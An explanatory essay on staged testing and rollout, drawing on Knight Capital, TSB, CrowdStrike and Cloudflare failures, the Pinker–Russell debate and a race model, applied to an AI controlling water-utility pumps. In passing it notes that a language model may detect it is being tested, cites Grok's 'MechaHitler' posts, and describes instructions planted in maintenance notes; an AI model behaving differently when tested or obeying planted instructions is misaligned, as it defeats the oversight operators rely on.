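A new nuclear reactor reaches full power in steps. Operators load the fuel, start a chain reaction at very low power and then raise the output, typically with tests at around 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. At a hold point, they may not continue until a named person or the regulator has accepted the results. At Finland's Olkiluoto 3, the owner found cracks in all four main feedwater pumps in October 2022, shortly after the reactor first reached full power, and regular production began only the following April. Chernobyl's reactor 4 shows the danger of leaving a test unfinished. By 1986, it had supplied electricity for more than two years without passing a test of whether its slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps in a blackout, and it exploded during another attempt at that test.

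### Why skipping becomes less visible

None of these histories suggests that companies facing a strong regulator simply skip testing. Boeing spent almost five years getting the MAX certified, and Cruise held every permit it needed. When Uber openly skipped a stage in California, the authorities stopped it within about a week. These cases were not randomly chosen, since they are all well known, and any successful concealment would be missing from the record. But a company selling an unapproved airliner would be easy to notice, so the absence of such cases is fairly good evidence that a regulator's power to refuse approval prevents companies from skipping stages openly.

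The failures occurred where regulators had limited oversight. Boeing employees made decisions on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA didn't fully understand how MCAS had changed. Merrell supplied thalidomide before commercial sale, when approval wasn't yet required. Uber moved its cars to a state with fewer rules. Cruise had permits, but they didn't ensure that its software could handle a person trapped under a car. Each company had done some testing, so a regulator that checked only for that would have learned little.

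A regulator of AI in infrastructure would face the same problems. If the vendor assesses its own pump-control AI, as the EU's AI Act generally allows, the regulator needs staff who can recognise a bad assessment. It must also be told whenever the AI is given more authority, and choose some of the test conditions itself.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A tablet sold ten years after approval should contain the same active substance as the one in the trial, and manufacturers need permission for important changes to how they make it. The model behind the pump AI, however, may change several times a year. Three phases of drug trials can take more than six years, and if the AI's trials took that long, the developer would probably have withdrawn the model that entered phase 1 before they finished. A regulator could require a shorter trial for each new version, but it would then have to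 judge how much of the old evidence still applied.

Drug approval is also tied to particular uses. In Vivo counts each combination of a drug and a disease as a separate programme, because a drug that treats one disease may do nothing for another. A general-purpose model might draft letters in one office and run pumps in another, and no trial could cover everything customers might ask of it. A regulator could more sensibly certify the whole product for one job, including the limits in the controllers and the staff who take over, which is closer to certifying an aircraft than a drug.

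Trial patients provide more independent evidence than copies of a model, because one patient's bad reaction doesn't normally cause the same reaction in all the others at once. A drug also can't detect that it is being tested, but a language model may, as could the software that Volkswagen's engineers built to recognise emissions tests. A large trial that finds no problems is therefore stronger evidence for a drug than for an AI.

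Driverless cars are the closest comparison, because they run machine-learning software that the company keeps updating. In California, a company needs new approval to extend its public service to new areas or driving conditions, but it can install many software updates without approval. A water regulator that copied these rules would control how many stations the AI could run, but it might not know which version of the AI was running them.

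## Staged rollout left to the company: trading, banking and internet services

Nobody outside the company has to approve an update to a trading program, a bank's website or an internet security service before it goes live. Regulators set general requirements for brokers and banks and can fine them after a failure, but the companies decide whether to release a change in stages. An American water utility that wants to install an AI is in much the same position.

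### Release, watch, widen, reverse

Large software companies commonly release a new version to a small share of their machines first. Engineers call this group a canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. They watch measurements such as the number of failed requests, then widen the release if these stay normal or restore the old version if they worsen.

Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, describes its staged releases in *Code Orange* (2025). Each team decides in advance which measurements would show that a release has succeeded, how fast to widen it and what to do if it fails. The new version first handles traffic from Cloudflare's own employees, then from a growing share of customers, starting with those who don't pay. If something looks wrong, software can automatically restore the old version.

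Companies stage their rollouts because changes cause many outages. Roughly 70 per cent of outages come from changes to a live system, according to *Change Management*, notes by a reader, l2dy, on Google's handbook for running large services. Hilton (2017), a Google engineer, explains that some bugs appear only under live traffic, however good the testing, and that Google now assumes every release may contain at least one. For big launches, Google has a dedicated team of engineers who give technical advice, according to its *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*.

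The 70 per cent is a rough share of outages, not of changes. If a company makes 10,000 changes a year and has ten outages, seven of them due to a change, only about one change in 1,400 causes an outage. Most changes would have worked without stages, so a company can skip the stages for a long time before doing so causes an outage.

Staged release works best for faults that are frequent and easy to see, and it works better with many machines. An update running on 85,000 computers accumulates 85,000 machine-hours in an hour, which would take the utility's 40 stations about 89 days. A crashed computer is also obvious, whereas a dangerous command to a pump may do no visible damage if a safety device catches it.

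A slow release can also hide a problem, as Lorin Hochstein argues in an article that SRE Weekly's *Issue #496* summarises. If a fault affects only 1 per cent of machines, it barely changes the company-wide average, so engineers have to compare the updated machines with the rest.

### Knight Capital's missing server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

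Knight had installed the update in stages. From 27 July, it copied the new code to a few servers a day, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the missed server.

The new code reused a signal that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that detected when a Power Peg order was complete, and didn't test Power Peg again.

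On 1 August, customers' orders started arriving with the signal. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it received no instruction to stop. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

The stages could hardly have revealed this. Knight had written the code for a stock exchange programme that began on 1 August, so the servers presumably received no orders with the signal until then. Knight copied the code in stages but did not stage its use. A real trial would have sent a few orders through each server and compared what went in with what came out. Knight had no control in place to make that comparison.

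Staff had a chance to catch the mistake that morning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the trading went wrong, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Returning to the old version is the standard remedy, but customers' orders still carried the signal that started Power Peg, so those servers began running it too. The utility could make a similar mistake by restoring an old version of its AI while the pump controllers kept their new settings.

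According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after an exercise and lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't broadly review whether other systems could send wrong orders.

Brokers already had a legal duty to control such risks, and their chief executives had to certify the controls every year. This rule had not led anyone at Knight to check the eighth server. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, the first under the rule.

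### TSB's single weekend

When the Spanish bank Sabadell bought the British bank TSB in 2015, TSB was still using the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Sabadell planned to move TSB to a new platform, and TSB expected the move to save it £160 million a year, Computer Weekly reports. Sabadell had hoped to finish by the end of 2017, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, but the main move took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Up to 1.9 million customers then couldn't bank online, some for several weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*.

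The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, describes the move as mostly a single event and says no major UK bank had attempted one of this scale and complexity. TSB says it worked in stages, moving cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app before the main event. Both descriptions are fair, because TSB moved its services in stages but most of its customers together. The early stages could test whether a service worked, but not whether the platform could handle about five million customers using everything at once.

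The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for TSB, concluded that the platform wasn't ready for the full customer base and that Sabis, Sabadell's IT company, wasn't ready to run it. Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes a former director as saying that, if the findings were right, Sabis had tested only one of TSB's two new data centres and had kept this from the board. According to the BBC, TSB accepted that testing both might have revealed the problems in time. A board's power to stop a project doesn't protect anyone if the board doesn't know what the tests left out.

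Moving customers in groups would have meant running the old and new systems side by side, and probably paying Lloyds for longer. Regulators later fined TSB about £48 million, less than four months of its expected savings, though locking out customers had other costs too.

### CrowdStrike's untested data

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

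CrowdStrike did release its software in stages. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The update that failed contained patterns of behaviour for the software to look for, which CrowdStrike stressed were configuration data and not code. The company sent these patterns out without stages so that it could respond quickly to new threats, and even customers who had deliberately stayed a version behind could receive them.

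CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of pattern that had 21 fields, when the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the last field, as did the company's 12 automated test cases, so the software had never needed the missing value. One of the July patterns was the first to require a specific value there, and the software crashed Windows when it tried to read a value that didn't exist. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the pattern because it was also written to expect 21 values.

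The company had relied on this program, on a stress test in March and on four earlier updates of the same type, all of which had worked. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a record of past successes, four successes out of four would give the next update about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding. Even that estimate holds only if the next update resembles the earlier ones, and this one used a field that they had not used.

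A short trial on a few of CrowdStrike's own computers would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The delay would probably have done little harm, because the update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, not to stop an attack already under way.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the affected software to come back online. CrowdStrike now tests every new set of patterns, tries it on a canary group, and waits to see the effects before each wider release. Customers can choose where and when they receive it. The software also now checks how many values it has before it reads one.

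### Cloudflare's instant settings

Sixteen months later, Cloudflare had a similar failure. The company uses a machine-learning model to tell bots from human visitors to websites. Every five minutes, its systems built a new file of the characteristics the model should consider and sent it to every machine on the network. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The file exceeded a limit of 200 entries, which caused the software that directs web traffic to fail. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors.

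Cloudflare's engineers staged the change to the database but not the release of the file it affected. Making the database change gradually made the fault harder to find for a while. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so the network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files alternated, and staff at first suspected an attack.

On 5 December, Cloudflare was rolling out a change in stages that let it inspect larger web requests, to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal test tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off with a separate system that updates every machine within seconds. They expected no effect on customers, but turning off the tool triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The bug affected websites accounting for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic for about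 25 minutes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* described turning off the tool as a seemingly innocent but global change.

The engineers had followed the standard procedure for the company's kill switch, which turns off a misbehaving rule, but nobody had ever used the switch on this kind of rule. Cloudflare also hadn't finished the changes it promised after the November outage, which were meant to stop single updates from causing such widespread damage.

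Two weeks later, Cloudflare acknowledged that it had never put configuration changes through the gates it used for software. It judged that near-instant changes were often useful but rarely necessary, and planned to put configuration through the same stages as software by the end of March 2026.

The improvements themselves caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task that was supposed to remove internet addresses only at customers' request. Because the task left a value blank in its request to the database, it received a list of every customer-owned address block and started deleting them. It worked through the list gradually, so an engineer was able to stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total. The outage still lasted more than six hours. Cloudflare had tested the steps that a customer would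 follow, but not what the task would do on its own.

In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that the plan was complete. It now releases most internal configuration changes in stages, and a machine that can't read a new file keeps using the old one. By the company's own assessment, a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic. The February outage offers some support for this, because a gradual change limited the damage.

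### How well the cases fit a pattern

These failures suggest that companies roll out their main releases in stages but skip the stages for changes they consider small, urgent or just data.

| Case | What the company did in stages | What it did all at once | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Copied the code to servers | Started using the code | No, it exempted nothing but also checked nothing |
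| TSB, 2018 | Moved individual services | Moved most customers and their data | No, this was its biggest change |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Released software | Sent out detection patterns | Yes, as urgent data |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Released software and changed the database | Sent out the model's file | Yes, as urgent data |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Released software and allowed larger requests | Turned off a test tool | Yes, as a small change |

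The exemption explains three of the five cases. In all five, a change took full effect before anyone had seen it work the same way on a smaller scale. A rule against exemptions would have helped CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. Knight needed someone to check each stage, and TSB needed to stage its rollout by customer as well as by service.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had treated code changes as risky and data changes as safe. But the damage a change can do depends more on how many machines it reaches, how fast it reaches them and whether anyone can undo it. A company could require a staged rollout for any change that can reach every machine within minutes, including an instruction to turn something off. This would slow some urgent fixes, but testing a change on a few hundred machines for even ten minutes would catch a fault that crashes every machine it reaches.

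These cases are well known because they failed, so they can't show how often companies skip stages. In one week in 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of a single system, or about 2,600 a year at that rate, and almost none of those will make the news. The record also over-represents companies that explain their failures, as Cloudflare does in unusual detail, or whose regulators explain them.

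The cases are somewhat better evidence that companies don't need a law to test their main products. Customers depend on CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, so both companies had built careful release processes. But neither extended its process to configuration data until after a major failure, and Cloudflare had a second outage before it had finished doing so.

### The equivalent changes to an AI

Many changes to an AI system could be exempted in the same way. A new prompt is a few lines of text in a settings file. A retrained model arrives as a file of numbers, much like the file that brought down Cloudflare's network. Permission to use another tool may be a single entry in a list of access rights, and Cloudflare's November outage began with a change to access rights. None of these looks like new software, but each can change what the AI does at all 40 pumping stations. The utility's rules on which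 changes require retesting will work only if the people making these edits recognise them as changes to the AI.

Some of those people will work for the vendor. Suppose the utility extends the AI's authority a few stations at a time, but the vendor keeps one prompt for all its customers on its own server. If the vendor edits that prompt, the change takes effect at once at every station the AI controls, including those of other utilities. CrowdStrike customers who stayed a version behind on the software were in this position, because they still received the faulty patterns. The utility therefore needs to control when it receives each type of change, not just each new version of the product.

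Urgency will be the hardest argument to resist. If the vendor discovers that attackers can plant instructions in maintenance notes, it will want to change the prompt everywhere immediately. A security company in that situation faces a dilemma, because its customers are exposed while it tests the fix. The utility can instead return the stations to their conventional controllers and test the new prompt before using it. It should practise this beforehand at every type of station, because Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers switched something off in a way nobody had tried before.

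## Reasons to test and reasons to skip

Boeing, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare all tested their products, but their tests left out something important. Steven Pinker's argument is about the bigger omission of giving an AI control without any testing.

### Pinker's argument

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker discusses several imagined disasters, including one in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody told it to care about the residents. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they assume that people are gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing how it works. They also assume that the AI is brilliant but too stupid to understand what its users meant.

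Pinker expects people to treat AI like any other technology, developing it in small steps and testing it before use. His evidence is the history of safety engineering. In 1900, Western societies tolerated large numbers of accidental deaths in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to improve rules, devices and designs. He says death rates from these accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century.

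The fall in deaths is good evidence that societies learn to control familiar dangers. It is weaker evidence about the first accident of a new kind, because the learning Pinker describes starts with accident statistics. Factory accidents happened often enough for engineers to see what worked. The utility's target allows for one burst main in 30 years, so its engineers would learn very little by waiting for accidents.

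### Whether critical uses adopt AI slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety concerns already slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Driverless cars took more than 20 years to develop, partly because companies could gain road experience only as fast as safety allowed.

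Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies have a commercial reason to be careful, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They point out that Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has done better than Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, and they believe safety was part of the reason. But California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits, so Cruise's troubles did not come from the market alone.

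The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress in AI, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the two men had looked only at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving the institutions they worked for. A hospital might spend months choosing approved software while its doctors consult a chatbot on their phones. The group also mentions that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after what the group describes as an untested update.

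The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers. Nobody can connect a chatbot to a pump controller just by opening an app. But an engineer could ask a chatbot what speed to set and then type in the answer. The utility would then be using an AI at the advice level that had not passed any tests.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The two groups disagree widely about the future of AI, but they agree that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and that tests often fail to detect when an AI doesn't behave as people want. They also expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that the AI is reliable. Their agreement is only weak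 evidence that operators will be cautious, because that also depends on what operators stand to gain.

### Russell's replies

The computer scientist Stuart Russell disagrees with Pinker about how much protection testing and good sense provide. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell answers people who dismiss the risks of advanced AI. He then debated Pinker on a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*.

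Russell argued that people may test a system thoroughly and still miss a fault. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and missed an error in its arithmetic circuits. Testing an AI that acts in the world is harder, because the testers have to predict how the AI and its surroundings will interact.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a medical example of a misleading test. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A tool for detecting burst mains could fail in the same way if its training records showed whether the utility had already sent a repair crew.

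Russell also doubts that clever people avoid foolish decisions. He described an exchange with Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Facebook. LeCun had said that someone would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system the wrong objective and use it worldwide. Russell asked about Facebook's practice of choosing posts to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that the company had stopped doing this years ago because it was the wrong objective.

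Pinker agreed in the debate that engineers should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control, and conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. But he thought that far-fetched disasters distracted clever people from real dangers such as climate change. He added that the complexity that makes an AI's failures hard to predict would also make an all-powerful AI hard to build. However, the utility's AI could burst a main without being all-powerful. Russell did not find it particularly plausible that AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. He thought a culture of safety consisted of people pointing out how things could fail.

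The most useful exchange for the utility was about fossil fuels. Russell compared the industry to an AI with a badly chosen objective. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people want energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. The same explanation could apply to testing. A company that skips it isn't necessarily foolish if somebody else will pay for any accident.

### When skipping pays

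Suppose a company could spend several more months testing a product. The delay would cost it $30 million and reduce the chance of a $2 billion accident from 4 to 1 per cent. The expected saving is:

(4% − 1%) × $2 billion = $60 million

If the company would bear the whole loss, testing leaves it $30 million better off. If it would bear only a quarter, with the public and other businesses bearing the rest, testing saves it $15 million but costs $30 million, so it skips the test. The company tests only if it would bear more than half the loss.

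According to Narayanan and Kapoor, such incentives have led companies to compete by cutting safety in industries including steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation. Customers could not easily judge how safe a product was, and companies could leave others to pay for accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say the problem goes away once regulation makes companies bear these costs.

The table shows how different rules would change the decision. The test always costs $30 million.

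| Who pays for the accident | What the company expects to save by testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays for everything | $60 million | Yes |
| The company pays a quarter | $15 million | No |
| The company is liable for everything but is worth only $400 million | $12 million | No |
| An insurer pays for everything and charges less after testing | $60 million | Yes |
| An insurer pays for everything and charges the same either way | Nothing | No |
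| The company pays a quarter, and a regulator catches one untested product in three and fines the company $50 million | About $32 million | Yes |

Liability works only if the victims can prove what caused the accident and the company can afford to pay. A company worth $400 million can't lose more than that, so it treats a $2 billion accident as a $400 million one. Compulsory insurance solves this problem, because the insurer has the money. To cover its expected payments, an insurer would charge $80 million without the test and $20 million with it. But to set those premiums, it would have to know that testing lowers the risk from 4 to 1 per cent. Accidents this rare leave few past claims to learn from, so the insurer would probably have to demand the same kind of evidence as the utility does at its gates.

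A regulator that can refuse approval takes away the option of skipping testing, and may also make testing cheaper. Suppose $20 million of the $30 million cost of testing comes from customers who switch to a rival that releases sooner. If every company has to test, nobody loses those sales, and the cost falls to $10 million. Even a company that bears only a quarter of the loss would then gain $5 million by testing.

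The calculation also depends on what managers believe about the risk and on how good the test is. If they think the test would reduce the risk only from 1 to 0.5 per cent, they expect it to save $10 million and will skip it, even if they would bear the whole loss. A poor test that reduces the risk only from 4 to 3 per cent saves $20 million, which isn't worth the delay either.

### A race between developers

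Competition can lead developers to neglect safety even when a resulting disaster would harm them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

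A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to the team, so it gains seε/μ. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a higher risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium, the gain and the cost are equal:

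se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. The next table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 1, which makes the largest possible lead in capability worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capabilities | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
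| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these examples, the danger grows with the number of teams and with their enmity. It also grows when teams learn how capable they are, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (a level of 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes a tenth of the possible precautions.

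As an exception, adding teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. This is because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

The finding about information applies only to information about capability, so it does not justify keeping safety tests or near-misses secret. Sharing them might build trust between teams, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend as a way to reduce enmity.

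The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, leaves out liability, insurance and small accidents from which teams could learn, and treats safety purely as a burden. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, a participant suggested adding a government regulator and argued that developers need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This argument applies to infrastructure, since a pump-control AI that kept bursting water mains would be hard to sell.

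The model fits a water utility poorly, because the utility serves its own area and gains little by adopting AI before the next town does. Vendors compete, but several can sell pump software at once, so coming second is not a catastrophe. The model is more relevant to companies racing to build the most capable general AI models, and their haste could affect the utility if a vendor's product uses one of those models.

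### Handing over control without deciding to

Pinker rejects scenarios in which engineers make one foolish decision to hand control to an AI. A utility could end up with an AI in control without anyone making that decision.

Suppose that in January, the AI recommends pump speeds and staff check each one. By April, the recommendations have been right so often that staff approve them without reading them. In July, to save time, a manager lets the software approve any change of less than 5 per cent. By December, somebody has raised this limit to 20 per cent, and the AI is setting nearly all the pump speeds by itself. Nobody has tested whether the AI is ready for this much control, because each change looked like a minor adjustment to the approval software.

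Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like the first part of this. Automation loses much of its benefit if a person has to approve every action, so they think that usually either people will approve actions without really checking them or a less safe competitor will win. They think companies will always be tempted to let an AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but expect the risks to discourage them from ceding too much control. The risks can only discourage companies that notice them, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how experts can become used to risks.

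The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The press and the presidential commission on the accident blamed managers for knowingly overriding their engineers under schedule and budget pressure, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of a 1996 book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

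Vaughan rejects this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She told Times Higher Education that she had expected to find broken rules, but that the actions she had mistaken for violations complied with NASA's rules. Engineers and managers had together come to see repeated signs of danger as normal.

NASA could not monitor the shuttle's O-rings in flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers had to wait for the shuttle to return before they could work out what had gone wrong and fix it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

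After each sign of danger, NASA reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. Each time, it used its previous decision as the standard, so over about nine years it came to accept damage that it would originally have considered too dangerous. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. With 95 per cent confidence, this record ruled out only failure rates above about 12 per cent per flight. It was also weak evidence about launching in unusual cold.

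Something similar could happen to the utility's reservoirs. Suppose the original rule is to keep them at least 40 per cent full. One night the AI lets a reservoir fall to 38 per cent, nothing happens, and staff accept it. A month later they judge 36 per cent against 38 instead of 40, and by the end of the year they are comfortable with 20. The utility should compare every deviation with the original limit and treat any change to that limit as a gate. It should also record how many commands take effect without anyone reading them, since a rise would mean the AI was gaining control that nobody had approved.

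Pinker considers step-by-step development a reason for confidence. Small steps make mistakes easier to catch if somebody checks each step against a fixed standard.

### What the developer and the utility stand to lose

A utility has more reason than a developer to insist on testing. It has legal duties to its customers, it can't move elsewhere after an accident, and it doesn't lose customers to a faster rival while it tests. The developer usually doesn't run the plant, and its contract may limit what it has to pay if something goes wrong.

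Suppose the pump AI would save the utility $1 million a year in electricity. The developer sells it directly to the utility for $200,000 a year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fee. Testing in shadow mode for 312 days would reduce the chance of a $200 million contamination accident from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

| | Utility | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting 312 days | $684,000 in lost savings, after the fee | $171,000 in lost fees |
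| Largest loss from an accident | $200 million | $200,000 |
| Expected saving from the test | $1 million | $1,000 |

Testing saves the utility a net $316,000, which it can spend on running the test. For the developer, the delay costs 171 times as much as the test would save. These figures are based on the assumption that the utility pays for the whole accident. If people who fell ill or taxpayers bore more than about a third of the loss, the utility would also save money by skipping the test. Even if it bore the whole loss, a small utility short of cash might skip the test, because it needs the electricity savings this year and the accident may never happen.

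An accident at one utility could also damage the developer's reputation and frighten away other customers. If that cost the developer about $34 million in business, testing would pay for the developer too. A large AI company could easily lose that much, but only if people blamed its product. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is fairly easy to trace a transport accident to a faulty product, whereas researchers still argue about the harm that social media causes. Investigators could trace a burst main to a command in the AI's records. They would find it harder to explain why people in one district fell ill a week after the pressure dropped, especially if the utility had not kept those records.

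The utility could make the developer more patient by raising the limit on the developer's liability, but few developers would accept $34 million of liability for a contract worth $200,000 a year. Paying the normal fee during shadow mode would be easier. This would cost the utility $171,000 and remove the developer's financial reason to hurry, while still leaving about $145,000 to run the test.

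## What AI developers and infrastructure operators have done

If developers gain more than utilities do from skipping tests, developers should have the worse record. Since 2025, AI companies have shortened tests, published safety reports late and weakened their promises to stop. In 2026, they also paused training and held back models, though often only after something had gone wrong.

### Shorter tests and late safety reports

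In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with the newer o3, according to a summary of the report in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, thought this was the time for more caution.

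The newspaper's sources also said that OpenAI had promised to test what its models could do after extra training in a dangerous subject such as biology, but had done this only with older, less capable models. They also complained that testers had sometimes examined an unfinished version of a model instead of the one customers received. Under the utility's rules, a new version would go back to an earlier step.

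OpenAI replied that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

The point about automation is partly convincing. A computer can ask a model 300 questions 59 times each and collect the 17,700 answers in an afternoon. But somebody has to think of the questions, and an expert can't think of many new ones with only a few days' access to the model. Outside testers still get little time. For example, Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days in 2026.

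Developers have released some models before publishing their safety reports. These reports, called system cards or model cards, list a developer's tests and results, and are often the only way for a vendor or utility to find out what the developer tested.

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model's safety beforehand. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping its promises.
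- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, because it didn't count the model as a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable.
- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results.

Because the report was late, customers used the model for weeks without knowing how it had performed in tests, though the delay doesn't prove that the tests themselves were missing or late. OpenAI did better with Astra. Its system card is dated 3 September 2026, the day the model's release began, and includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo.

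xAI's explanation of the "MechaHitler" posts, which Grok wrote the day before Grok 4 came out, is more worrying for a utility. The company blamed a change to the software and instructions around the model, not the model itself, and said the change had been live for 16 hours. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had made the same kind of mistake, by taking less care over a change that didn't look like a new product.

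### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the day after the company released GPT-4.1, requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier (a level called High). If a model could open up entirely new routes (Critical), OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, pointed out that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns.

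The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the other developer's.

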